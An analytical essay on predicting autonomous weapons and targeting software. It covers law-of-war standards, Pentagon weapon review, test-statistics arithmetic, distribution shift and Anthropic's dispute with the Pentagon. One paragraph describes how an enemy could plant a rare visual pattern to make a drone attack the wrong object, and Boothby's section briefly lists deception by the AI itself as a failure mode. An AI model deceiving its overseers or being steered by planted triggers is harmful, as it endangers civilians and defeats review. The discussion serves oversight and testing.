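# Predicting what a weapon will do, and whether following the rules is enough

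## What has to be predicted, and by what standard a strike is judged

Armed forces use machines to make part of the decision to kill. Some weapons find and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. Other systems search drone video, intercepted calls or satellite images and propose a target, and a person then decides whether to strike. Both kinds of system raise the questions of whether people can know the result beforehand, and whether people who each follow the rules can still bring about killings that are morally unacceptable.

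Whether a weapon's behavior can be predicted and whether following the rules is enough are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse because both tend to come up after a strike has killed the wrong people and someone wants to know why. If nobody foresaw what the machine would do, more testing might help. But sometimes the machine did what everyone expected and the rules allowed it, and more testing would not change the rules.

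### Two kinds of system and the decision gap

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation with a mandate to uphold the law of war, uses nearly the same words in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), and counts searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target as part of selecting it. A 2012 Pentagon directive, quoted in Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also uses nearly the same words.

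Even a simple weapon can meet the definition. An anti-personnel landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and according to the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, mines may count as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Most of the weapons that met the definition in 2019 ran on simple fixed rules. An air defence system, for example, fires if its sensors detect an object moving on a certain path within a certain range of speeds. A 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 154 existing systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 fell within the ICRC's definition, and 50 recognised targets for a human operator, who then decided whether to attack.

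*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a commander can turn it off. Its example is a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving within a set area. The gun counts as autonomous because it selects and engages targets by itself while it is on.

A decision-support system is software that gathers data or proposes targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, expect such software to help commanders analyse a battlefield faster, and think it could improve respect for the law by giving them detailed legal assessments to use in their decisions. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence, and the more they rely on that output, the more their own decision becomes a formality.

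Suppose enemy artillery is shelling a bridge from armoured vehicles, and a captain has to stop it. She could launch a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles until its sensors find something to hit. She sets the type of target (a certain mobile gun), the area (six kilometres by four) and the time (the next forty minutes), and the machine determines which vehicle it hits, where and when. Alternatively, software could mark a vehicle behind a barn as a mobile gun, with a confidence of 91 per cent, and she has two minutes to approve a strike. In that case she chooses the vehicle, the place and the moment, but she hasn't decided the grounds for picking out this vehicle from several thousand, or which data to base them on.

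The decision gap is the difference between what a person decides and what the machine determines. The munition creates this gap after the captain acts, whereas the software had already created it before she sat down.

*Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2018) describes the gap as it arises with munitions, and reports the argument that a user who specifies only a target signature, an area and a time period is not applying her intent to each specific attack. A gunner who shells a wood doesn't choose who dies in it either, but he does choose the wood and the moment, and he can look at the wood first.

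### Output, effect and harm

The captain might have to predict three things. The first is the system's output, such as which object the munition locks on to, or what label and percentage the software prints. The second is the physical effect, including whether the warhead explodes, where the fragments fly, and whether the barn collapses. The third is the harm to people, which depends on who was in the barn.

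Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The software may correctly identify a gun and the warhead may work as designed, yet the strike may still kill a family sheltering in a barn. If the software mistakes a harvester for a gun, the strike may destroy the machine in an empty field and hurt no one. A developer's accuracy figure usually measures only the software's output, not whom the strike harms.

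The ICRC makes a related distinction between predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing how a system carries out its task, and predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing the outcome of activating it in particular circumstances. A landmine is very predictable in the narrow sense, since anything above a certain weight sets it off, but very unpredictable in the broad sense, since nobody knows who will step on it or when. That indiscriminate effect led states to agree to a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. A loitering munition built to home in on radars is similar. It targets only one type of radar signal, but the user does not know which radar it will find or whether civilians live nearby.

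All autonomous weapons are to some degree unpredictable in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from training data, can make the process unpredictable too. Users can reduce the uncertainty by limiting the task, the area and the time. For example, a munition that flies over open fields for forty minutes will encounter fewer unexpected situations than one that flies over a market town for six hours.

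Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do, and with what effects, in a given setting. It therefore depends on the setting as well as the machine, and a forecast made for one setting may not hold in another. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

### Predictable, reliable, understandable

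Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from two demands on military AI. It should do what people expect, which is predictability, and it should do so for reasons they can understand, which is understandability. Reliability is a separate property, defined as how often a system does what its designers built it to do under stated conditions. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, draw on the UNIDIR study to distinguish reliability from predictability, since a system can fail in ways that people foresee. For example, a rifle that always jams on its thirtieth round is unreliable but predictable. A landmine may be reliable even though no one can predict who its victims will be.

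An outcome can be correct and still be unpredictable. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, include such outcomes in their "predictability problem". For example, the captain's munition might find a real gun that no one knew about, parked against the wall of a clinic. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends the point to decision-support systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their behaviour in use is hard to anticipate even when they work as designed, though the paper adds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

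The British campaign group Article 36 argues that users who do not sufficiently understand a system lose the ability to predict it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) likewise holds that opaque systems bring some unavoidable unpredictability. Both claims are plausible, but prediction depends less on understanding than they suggest. People can forecast from a long track record without knowing the mechanism, as doctors did with aspirin for decades. They can also understand a mechanism completely and still not know what it will do to whom, as with a mine. Understanding does help people recognise when a track record stops applying, which is useful in war, where the enemy works hard to create conditions that nobody tested. But understanding comes in degrees and varies with the user. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn that neither predictability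 nor understandability is a fixed or universally measurable quality.

Suppose one in ten of the vehicles that the captain's software marks as guns is not a gun. Over many uses, the number of errors is very predictable. If the errors are independent, a thousand proposals will contain about a hundred wrong ones, and nineteen times out of twenty the count will fall between roughly 81 and 119, which is precise enough for a staff officer to plan around. But all the captain can learn from the error rate about the vehicle behind the barn is that there is a one-in-ten chance it is not a gun. The probability of at least one error in *n* approvals is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half at the seventh approval and reaches about 88 per cent at the twentieth.

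That arithmetic depends heavily on errors being independent. Software that errs in 4 per cent of its proposals by day and 34 per cent by night also errs once in ten overall, if one proposal in five comes at night. A captain who works nights and trusts the average will underestimate her risk by a factor of more than three. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would remove it. Whatever uncertainty remains once she knows everything she could know is aleatory, meaning that it is due to chance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) applies both words to AI systems, but its subject is how far users feel able to predict a system, and the captain may feel confident at night even though the software errs more often then.

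An error rate of "once in ten" is also unusable unless we know whether it counts errors among all the vehicles examined or only among those flagged as guns. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are guns, and the software mislabels a tenth of the guns and a tenth of the rest, it will flag 18 guns and 98 other vehicles. Fewer than one flag in six would then be right.

UNIDIR (2021), in an abstract of its work on data problems, uses the term "known unknowns" for failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate individually. Spazian and colleagues see a paradox in them. It may be impossible to hold a person responsible for a malfunction that no one could specifically anticipate, yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a basis for anticipating harm. The captain, for instance, cannot say which of her approvals will be wrong, but she has reason to expect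 that one will be.

### The guidance around a strike

Guidance is everything that tells military personnel how to act, including law, rules of engagement, doctrine, training, checklists and system manuals. Compliance means acting as the guidance requires, whatever the result. Forces use different procedures and shorten them when time is limited, but the usual order is as follows.

1. **Weapon review.** Before a state fields a new weapon, its lawyers check whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires this of its parties (the campaign group took its name from it). The check leans on tests, which cannot cover every situation. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* accordingly treats findings about reliability as guides to where and how a force may use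 a weapon, and less as a blanket pass or fail.
2. **Rules of engagement.** Commanders set out when their forces may open fire, at whom and with what.
3. **Target verification.** Someone checks that the object of the attack is a military one.
4. **Estimate of civilian harm.** Staff work out who is likely to be near the target and what the chosen munition would do to them.
5. **Legal advice.** A military lawyer, where one is available, advises on whether the attack would be lawful.
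6. **Approval.** A commander with the authority to do so orders the strike or refuses it.

The sequence depends on having a particular target to examine by the third step, but for the loitering munition there is none. The captain has to verify and estimate for every place in twenty-four square kilometres where the drone might find something, which in practice means judging the area and trusting the sensor. With decision-support software there is a target, but the analyst who verifies it may be looking at images the software selected, and the lawyer may be reading the analyst's summary, so six completed checks can rest on one piece of evidence.

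### What people could know at the time

Lawyers distinguish between judging an act ex ante, by what people could have known beforehand, and ex post, by what happened. They apply the law of war mainly ex ante.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets the central duties. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a precaution required of a headquarters with a week to plan may not be required of a platoon under fire. *Targeting people* (2019), by the organisation Article 36, lists the duties of constant care and verification among the existing rules that protect people in war, along with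 the ban on attacking anyone who is wounded or has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

Article 57 also contains the rule of proportionality. An attacker must refrain from any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the number of dead afterwards matters only as evidence of what the attacker ought to have expected. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept proportionality as customary law.

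The classic precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, who commanded German troops retreating through northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, and his men burned the towns and villages of Finnmark and drove out the inhabitants. The pursuit did not come. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg found that, with hindsight, the destruction had not been militarily necessary. It still acquitted him on that charge, though it convicted him on others, because he could honestly have concluded from the situation as it appeared to him that the need was urgent. Lawyers have since drawn from the case the general rule that a commander should be judged only by the information available at the time.

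Honesty alone is not enough. In its 2003 ruling on General Stanislav Galić's role in the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander who chooses not to check that information cannot use his ignorance as a defense. If the captain's unit had the night-time error rate on file, the rate counts as something she could have known.

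On a generous reading of Rendulic, a machine's unpredictability excuses the person who uses it, because the less she could foresee, the less she can be blamed for. The ICRC argues instead that a commander who cannot foresee the consequences of activating a weapon will find it difficult to meet her legal duties at all, and it has since proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC's argument is stronger, at least where the user knows that she cannot foresee the result. Her ignorance is then part of the information available to her, and her decision to launch must be judged on that information. The generous reading is still persuasive where she had good reason to trust the machine and it behaved in a way that nobody could have expected. Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would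 be excessive. That duty has little practical effect if no one can see what the munition has found or call it back.

### Three verdicts on one strike

Legal compliance is not the only standard for judging a strike. The ICRC points out that ethical revulsion at weapons such as landmines came before the law, and that a soldier may decline to shoot a lawful target for reasons no treaty contains. For these ethical judgments, the philosopher Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) provides two useful terms. An act is evidence-relative wrong if it is wrong given the evidence the agent had, and fact-relative wrong if it is wrong given all the facts.

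Say the captain approves the strike behind the barn, and the vehicle turns out to be a harvester. Four farm workers die.

The strike may well have been compliant. The rules of engagement covered mobile guns, an analyst confirmed the image, the estimate of civilian harm stayed under the limit, and the lawyer had no objection.

Whether she was right to approve the strike on the evidence depends on details that no checklist mentioned. If it was harvest time, the shelling had stopped an hour earlier, and the two-minute limit was set only by habit, then she had reason to wait, and approving was wrong even though every rule allowed it. If instead the bridge was under fire and full of refugees, the same approval may have been right.

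A strike can be judged by whether its result was acceptable. Here four people died for no military gain, and neither the paperwork nor the captain's good reasons change that. An officer who ignores every rule and fires on a hunch may, by luck, hit a real gun and hurt no one else. Philosophers disagree about how much such luck should count when we blame people. Official inquiries tend to avoid judging the result. Spazian and colleagues say a review after use should establish whether those responsible reasonably anticipated the effects, took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm, and otherwise followed the law and the rules of engagement. A strike can meet all of these conditions and still kill four farm workers. If their deaths seem to call for blame but no person is a fitting target of it, philosophers call the case a responsibility gap.

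## Approving a weapon before use: what reviews and tests can show

Before a captain can launch a loitering munition, her government has to approve it for its forces. That is the best time to find out what the weapon does, because the tests take place outside combat and engineers can repeat a trial that puzzled them. Their figures will be used for years in the manual, the lawyer's advice and the estimate of civilian harm. Suppose the captain's munition, a small drone that looks for one model of mobile gun, is still a prototype that the US Army would like to buy.

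### What the treaty and the Pentagon require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to begin its legal review of a new weapon when it first studies or develops the weapon. The state must also review weapons it buys from foreign makers. But the treaty doesn't prescribe a test method or an error rate. No outside body checks the result of the review, and states seldom publish it.

For the drone, the hardest legal question comes from Article 51(4), which *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* quotes when discussing unreliable machines. The article forbids attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. This might cover a drone that often mistook harvesters for guns, though the treaty does not set a maximum error rate.

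The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews its weapons and has an additional policy for autonomous ones, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense updated the directive in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, questioned whether the deadline left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. The deadline passed on 3 September, and in early December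 it was still unclear whether a new text existed, so the 2023 rules are the ones to apply to the drone.

### The drone goes through the review

The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted. The drone's route to approval therefore has to be inferred from the directive's text.

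Officials would first classify the weapon, because only some weapons go to the most senior reviewers. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The captain specifies a model of gun and an area, so her drone is autonomous and needs the senior review. If she used the same drone to attack only four guns that a scout had just seen, it would be semi-autonomous, and an army that intended to use it only this way could skip the senior review.

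Even that distinction is hard to maintain in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a particular tank formation, twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now search the area for them one by one. If it did, it would be choosing targets that no person had selected.

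The directive exempts some other weapons from senior review, including those that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden attacks or salvos, provided an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so these reviewers would apparently never examine the software that marked the vehicle behind the captain's barn, although that software might do more than the drone to determine who dies. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

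The drone needs approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design and the test plans. They must verify that the drone can keep to a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, the same panel, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering, reviews the results, the training and the controls. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

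The tests come between the two approvals. They must provide "sufficient confidence" that the drone works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. If the drone cannot stay within its limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It gives no maximum failure rate, but assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

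### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the Army will accept a drone that makes fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000 flights. Testers fly it *n* times over a mixture of guns, harvesters and lorries, and it never attacks the wrong target. This would not show that the failure rate is zero, because a drone that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights on average would usually make no mistakes in its first 100.

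If the drone has the same chance *p* of a wrong attack on every flight, and the flights are independent, then the chance of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors, who face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a side effect. The exact formula requires 2,995 failure-free trials to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000.

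| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong attacks expected in 1,000 at that rate | Wrong attacks expected in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 |

The true error rate may be far below the bound, since the test shows only which rates would make a clean run unlikely. It may also be above the bound, because a drone that errs on average once in 1,000 flights still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 3,000 flights without an error. If one flight fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n for n flights, so testers need about 4,700 flights to claim the same bound.

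If a weapon has a failure rate of one in 1,000, an army that launches 1,000 attacks can expect one wrong attack, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Over 10,000 attacks it can expect ten, with about a 95 per cent chance that the number will be between 5 and 17. Anyone who had read the test report could predict this, and officials who accepted the threshold accepted roughly that many wrong attacks, even if nobody had calculated the number for them.

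The result also depends on what counts as a trial. The Army wants an error rate per flight, but an engineer may report one per vehicle examined. Suppose the drone passes over 200 civilian vehicles before it finds a gun, and has a one-in-1,000 chance of mistaking each vehicle for a gun. The chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle before it reaches the gun is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. To get below one wrong attack in 1,000 flights, the error rate per vehicle would have to be about one in 200,000, and supporting that figure would take about 600,000 examinations without an error. Recorded video can supply that many examinations much more cheaply than flying can, provided the recordings resemble what the drone will meet.

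Running many trials is easier than making them independent. Three hundred flights on one sunny day, over the same six vehicles in the same field, mostly repeat each other. In the extreme case, where all flights on a given day succeed or fail together, ten days of testing amount to only ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26 per cent.

### When the software changes

These calculations assume that the drone in the field is the same as the one tested. Yet the directive sensibly requires the Pentagon to show, before fielding a weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, such as attacking harvesters. The 3,000 clean trials were run with the old program. If an update changes only the radio, engineers may be able to show that it leaves target recognition untouched and keep the old evidence. If they retrain the network that recognises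 guns, they may change its response to every image, including images it previously identified correctly.

A force that retrained the drone each month would need about 36,000 trials a year without a failure to have the same assurance after every update. With only 300 such trials per update, it could claim only that the failure rate was below one in 100. The directive is vaguer, calling for "appropriate" verification and testing after each change to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse.

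Repeated testing can also make a weapon look more reliable than it is. If the drone fails twice in 3,000 trials, its makers fix those two cases, and it then passes the same trials, the second result is weak evidence because the makers already knew what the trials were. Using new trials only partly solves this. A version whose true failure rate is one in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 new trials without a failure, so if the makers submit fourteen such versions, there is a better than even chance that at least one passes by luck. A reviewer who sees only the report on the successful version would not know about the other thirteen.

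A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reviewers can catch mistakes in code, but they can tell much less about what a retrained network has learned.

The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is fair, since a base without a working defence can lose people too. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change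 creates new risk. But often they can't tell whether retraining a system has created new risk without running the tests that this rule lets them skip.

### From the test range to the war

Even a perfect test of a drone whose software never changed would give a failure rate only for the conditions of the test. If the drone made three thousand flights without a failure on a range in Arizona, that would be evidence that it is reliable there, but it could still fail more often elsewhere. NSPM-11 defines robustness separately from reliability, as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.

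Few figures on military target recognition are public, and the best-known ones are several years old, but they show how much a change in conditions can matter. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%*, Tucker (2021) reported an Air Force general's account of an experimental program for spotting missiles. The program had worked on images of a single missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about a quarter of the time, but its confidence score, the kind of figure the captain is supposed to rely on, stayed at about 90 per cent.

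*AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps on Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in images. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and in snow Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Newer software may cope with snow far better. An army can find out by testing it in snow, and can ground drones that use it in weather it has not been tested in. So distribution shift is partly manageable, as long as people recognise when conditions have changed.

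The arithmetic above treats failures as random, but an enemy can cause them deliberately. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains a pattern that makes the drone attack the wrong object, such as a certain arrangement of pipes on a flatbed lorry. The drone would have about a 74 per cent chance of never meeting that pattern in 3,000 trials, so it would probably pass. An enemy who discovered the pattern could reproduce it wherever he liked, so a rare failure could become routine. He might use it to make the drone waste munitions, or park the lorry near a hospital and film the result. Gallego warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

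The directive asks for tests against adaptive adversaries for this reason. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, all eight Marines reached it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot had learned to recognise people walking. Letting soldiers try to fool the machine is a good test, and this one cost almost nothing, but it can't show how often the robot would be fooled by tricks those eight Marines didn't think of.

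Ordinary conditions can cause problems in combination. Twenty conditions that may each be present or absent, such as snow, smoke, low sun, a camouflage net or a damaged lens, produce just over a million combinations, and 3,000 trials can cover at most 0.3 per cent of them. Trials may not need to cover every combination, however. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that the failures they studied in several kinds of software each depended on no more than six conditions at once, and mostly on one or two. Fewer than a dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of the twenty conditions. But they studied conventional programs, and a network that has learned its own rules from images may not follow the same pattern.

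The drone will also operate alongside other machines. If one drone sets a lorry on fire, a second may mistake the heat for a running engine, and testing each drone separately would never reveal this problem. Testing did not prevent Patriot air-defence batteries from shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which in practice has to mean running systems together and watching for surprises.

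A test range can't reproduce all of this, so much depends on what people learn after fielding. The directive requires monitoring that detects changes in a weapon's setting, data and use, but the Pentagon may not have the practices or the staff to do this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including weapons. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were still at an early stage. However, the division that manages education on the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had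 also filled only three of its ten posts by February.

Combat itself could become the test. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027. Its planners wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat results avoid the gap between the test range and the battlefield, though they may not carry over to the next war. But people living in the area are harmed when a trial fails, and failures will be poorly counted. Testers on a range know what every vehicle is, whereas after a real strike there may be only a wreck behind enemy lines. If nobody investigates a wrong attack, it is recorded as a success.

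### What a proof can cover

Proving from the program itself that the drone will never attack the wrong thing would be better than relying on trials, which leave so much uncertain. No method can do this for programs in general, for a reason that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem.

If a checker could correctly determine whether any program would eventually stop on any input, a programmer could use it to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If the answer is "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, so it cannot exist.

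Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, extend the argument to harm. A program can be written to run any chosen calculation and harm a person if the calculation ever finishes. A general method for deciding whether programs do harm could therefore also decide whether any calculation finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do that for every calculation. The same reasoning applies if the harm is replaced with a command to fire, so no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever fire on a civilian.

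An army needs to check only the program it will use, not every possible program, and it can require the makers to write that program so that checking is feasible, with a fixed amount of memory and no open-ended loops. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Neural networks are harder to check, but in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

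A proof of this kind could cover the limits the captain sets. Engineers might prove that the drone never releases its warhead outside the six-by-four-kilometre area or after the fortieth minute, because those limits are conditions on numbers inside the computer. But the position the computer calculates can be wrong. If an enemy fakes the satellite-navigation signal, the drone can end up circling over the wrong valley even though the proof is still valid.

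Target recognition can't be proved correct, because a proof needs an exact statement and nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what separates every gun from every harvester. That would be true even if Turing's theorem were false, so the halting problem adds little to the practical case against the drone. People who cite it to argue that no autonomous weapon can ever be predictable claim more than it proves. It is more useful to verify the boundaries and keep them tight, since testing has to cover whatever can happen inside them.

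### Reliable for whom, and where

In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood objects to the search for a single reliability figure, on which much of the review depends. He argues that one can ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, but not whether it is reliable in general. Even how often a rifle jams depends on where it is used and who is using it. It may jam less in a temperate forest than in a tropical one, and more in a desert than in either, and a sandstorm can change the rate within an hour. A trained marine who clears sand from the breech may get better results in a desert than a novice gets in a laboratory.

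He next argues that a system must be predictable to count as reliable, and that predictability depends on who is predicting, just as a dog's owner can predict a dog that baffles a stranger. This step is weaker, because a weapon can be reliable without being predictable, as a landmine may be. But his practical conclusion still holds if the stated conditions include who is using the weapon. If engineers obtained a figure by operating the drone themselves, the Army cannot use it to predict how the drone will perform with a tired platoon that had two days' training.

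Wood also uses the case of radar-homing missiles, which generally lock on to the strongest radio source in view and cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. If someone fires one where both are present and it hits the civilian source, the missile has worked as its designers intended, and the user is at fault. That seems right for a weapon whose weakness can be stated in one sentence of a manual. Nobody can write such a sentence for the captain's drone, because its makers do not fully know which features of a gun it has learned to detect. The harder it is to identify the limits a weapon has acquired in training, the less fair it is to blame users for exceeding them.

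Wood's comparison is more useful for setting a standard. He would compare people using an autonomous weapon with people using conventional weapons, since a crew always maintains the machine and sends it out. If artillery would have killed more bystanders in the same forest, a drone that errs once in 100 attacks may still be the better choice. In the captain's case, that means asking what else she could have used to save the bridge.

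### Whether an unexplained output can discriminate

William Boothby, a retired air commodore who helped run the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether a process can count as discriminating under Article 51(4) when nobody can explain its outcome. He also asks whether good test results can substitute for an explanation.

Article 51(4) of the treaty concerns whether the attacker can direct a weapon and limit its effects. It does not require an explanation of how the weapon works inside, so an opaque weapon could still comply. Wood makes a related point about combat dogs, which may be very reliable even though their handlers cannot see how they think. If explanation were a legal requirement in itself, dogs and many soldiers would fail it.

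Boothby worries that a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same reasoning later with disastrous results. Suppose every gun on the test range had left fresh tracks in the mud, and a drone had learned to look for the tracks. It would pass 3,000 trials and then mistake a harvester for a gun. A reviewer who was given an explanation of how the drone identified targets could spot the problem before it was used. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to hope that somebody had thought to test it with a gun on a road and a tractor in a wet field.

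Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds by purpose, requiring near certainty for a decision to use nuclear weapons. National policy would set the thresholds, and testers would measure each system against them. That seems workable, but somebody has to decide how many wrong attacks are tolerable, and the directive gives no number. Some governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would rather prohibit unpredictable systems.

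He grants that humans also make mistakes, perhaps more often as war speeds up. But he suggests that people can usually identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, whereas with AI they may find out what went wrong too late or never. That is a strong reason to prefer human judgment when the error rates are close. It weakens as the machine's advantage grows, because being able to explain a human error doesn't help the people a more accurate weapon would have spared.

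A commander may assume that the weapons her state issues are lawful within the limits it sets for their use, so much depends on the review. Reviewers normally consider only the intended circumstances of use. Boothby therefore wants testers to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the weapon will meet, and to work from a complete list of what can make it fail, from enemy hacking to deception by the AI itself. Nobody can know that such a list is complete. If a commander stays within the limits and the weapon fails for a reason not on the list, she can point to the approval, the reviewers to the test report, and the testers to the conditions they were asked to cover.

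### A developer's objection and the Pentagon's answer

In early 2026, the question of whether AI was reliable enough for weapons led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have removed its limits on using the models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. DW reported that the Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose" and that officials threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply.

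Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement the company published on 26 February that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But he also wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and that the company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, which the department had not accepted.

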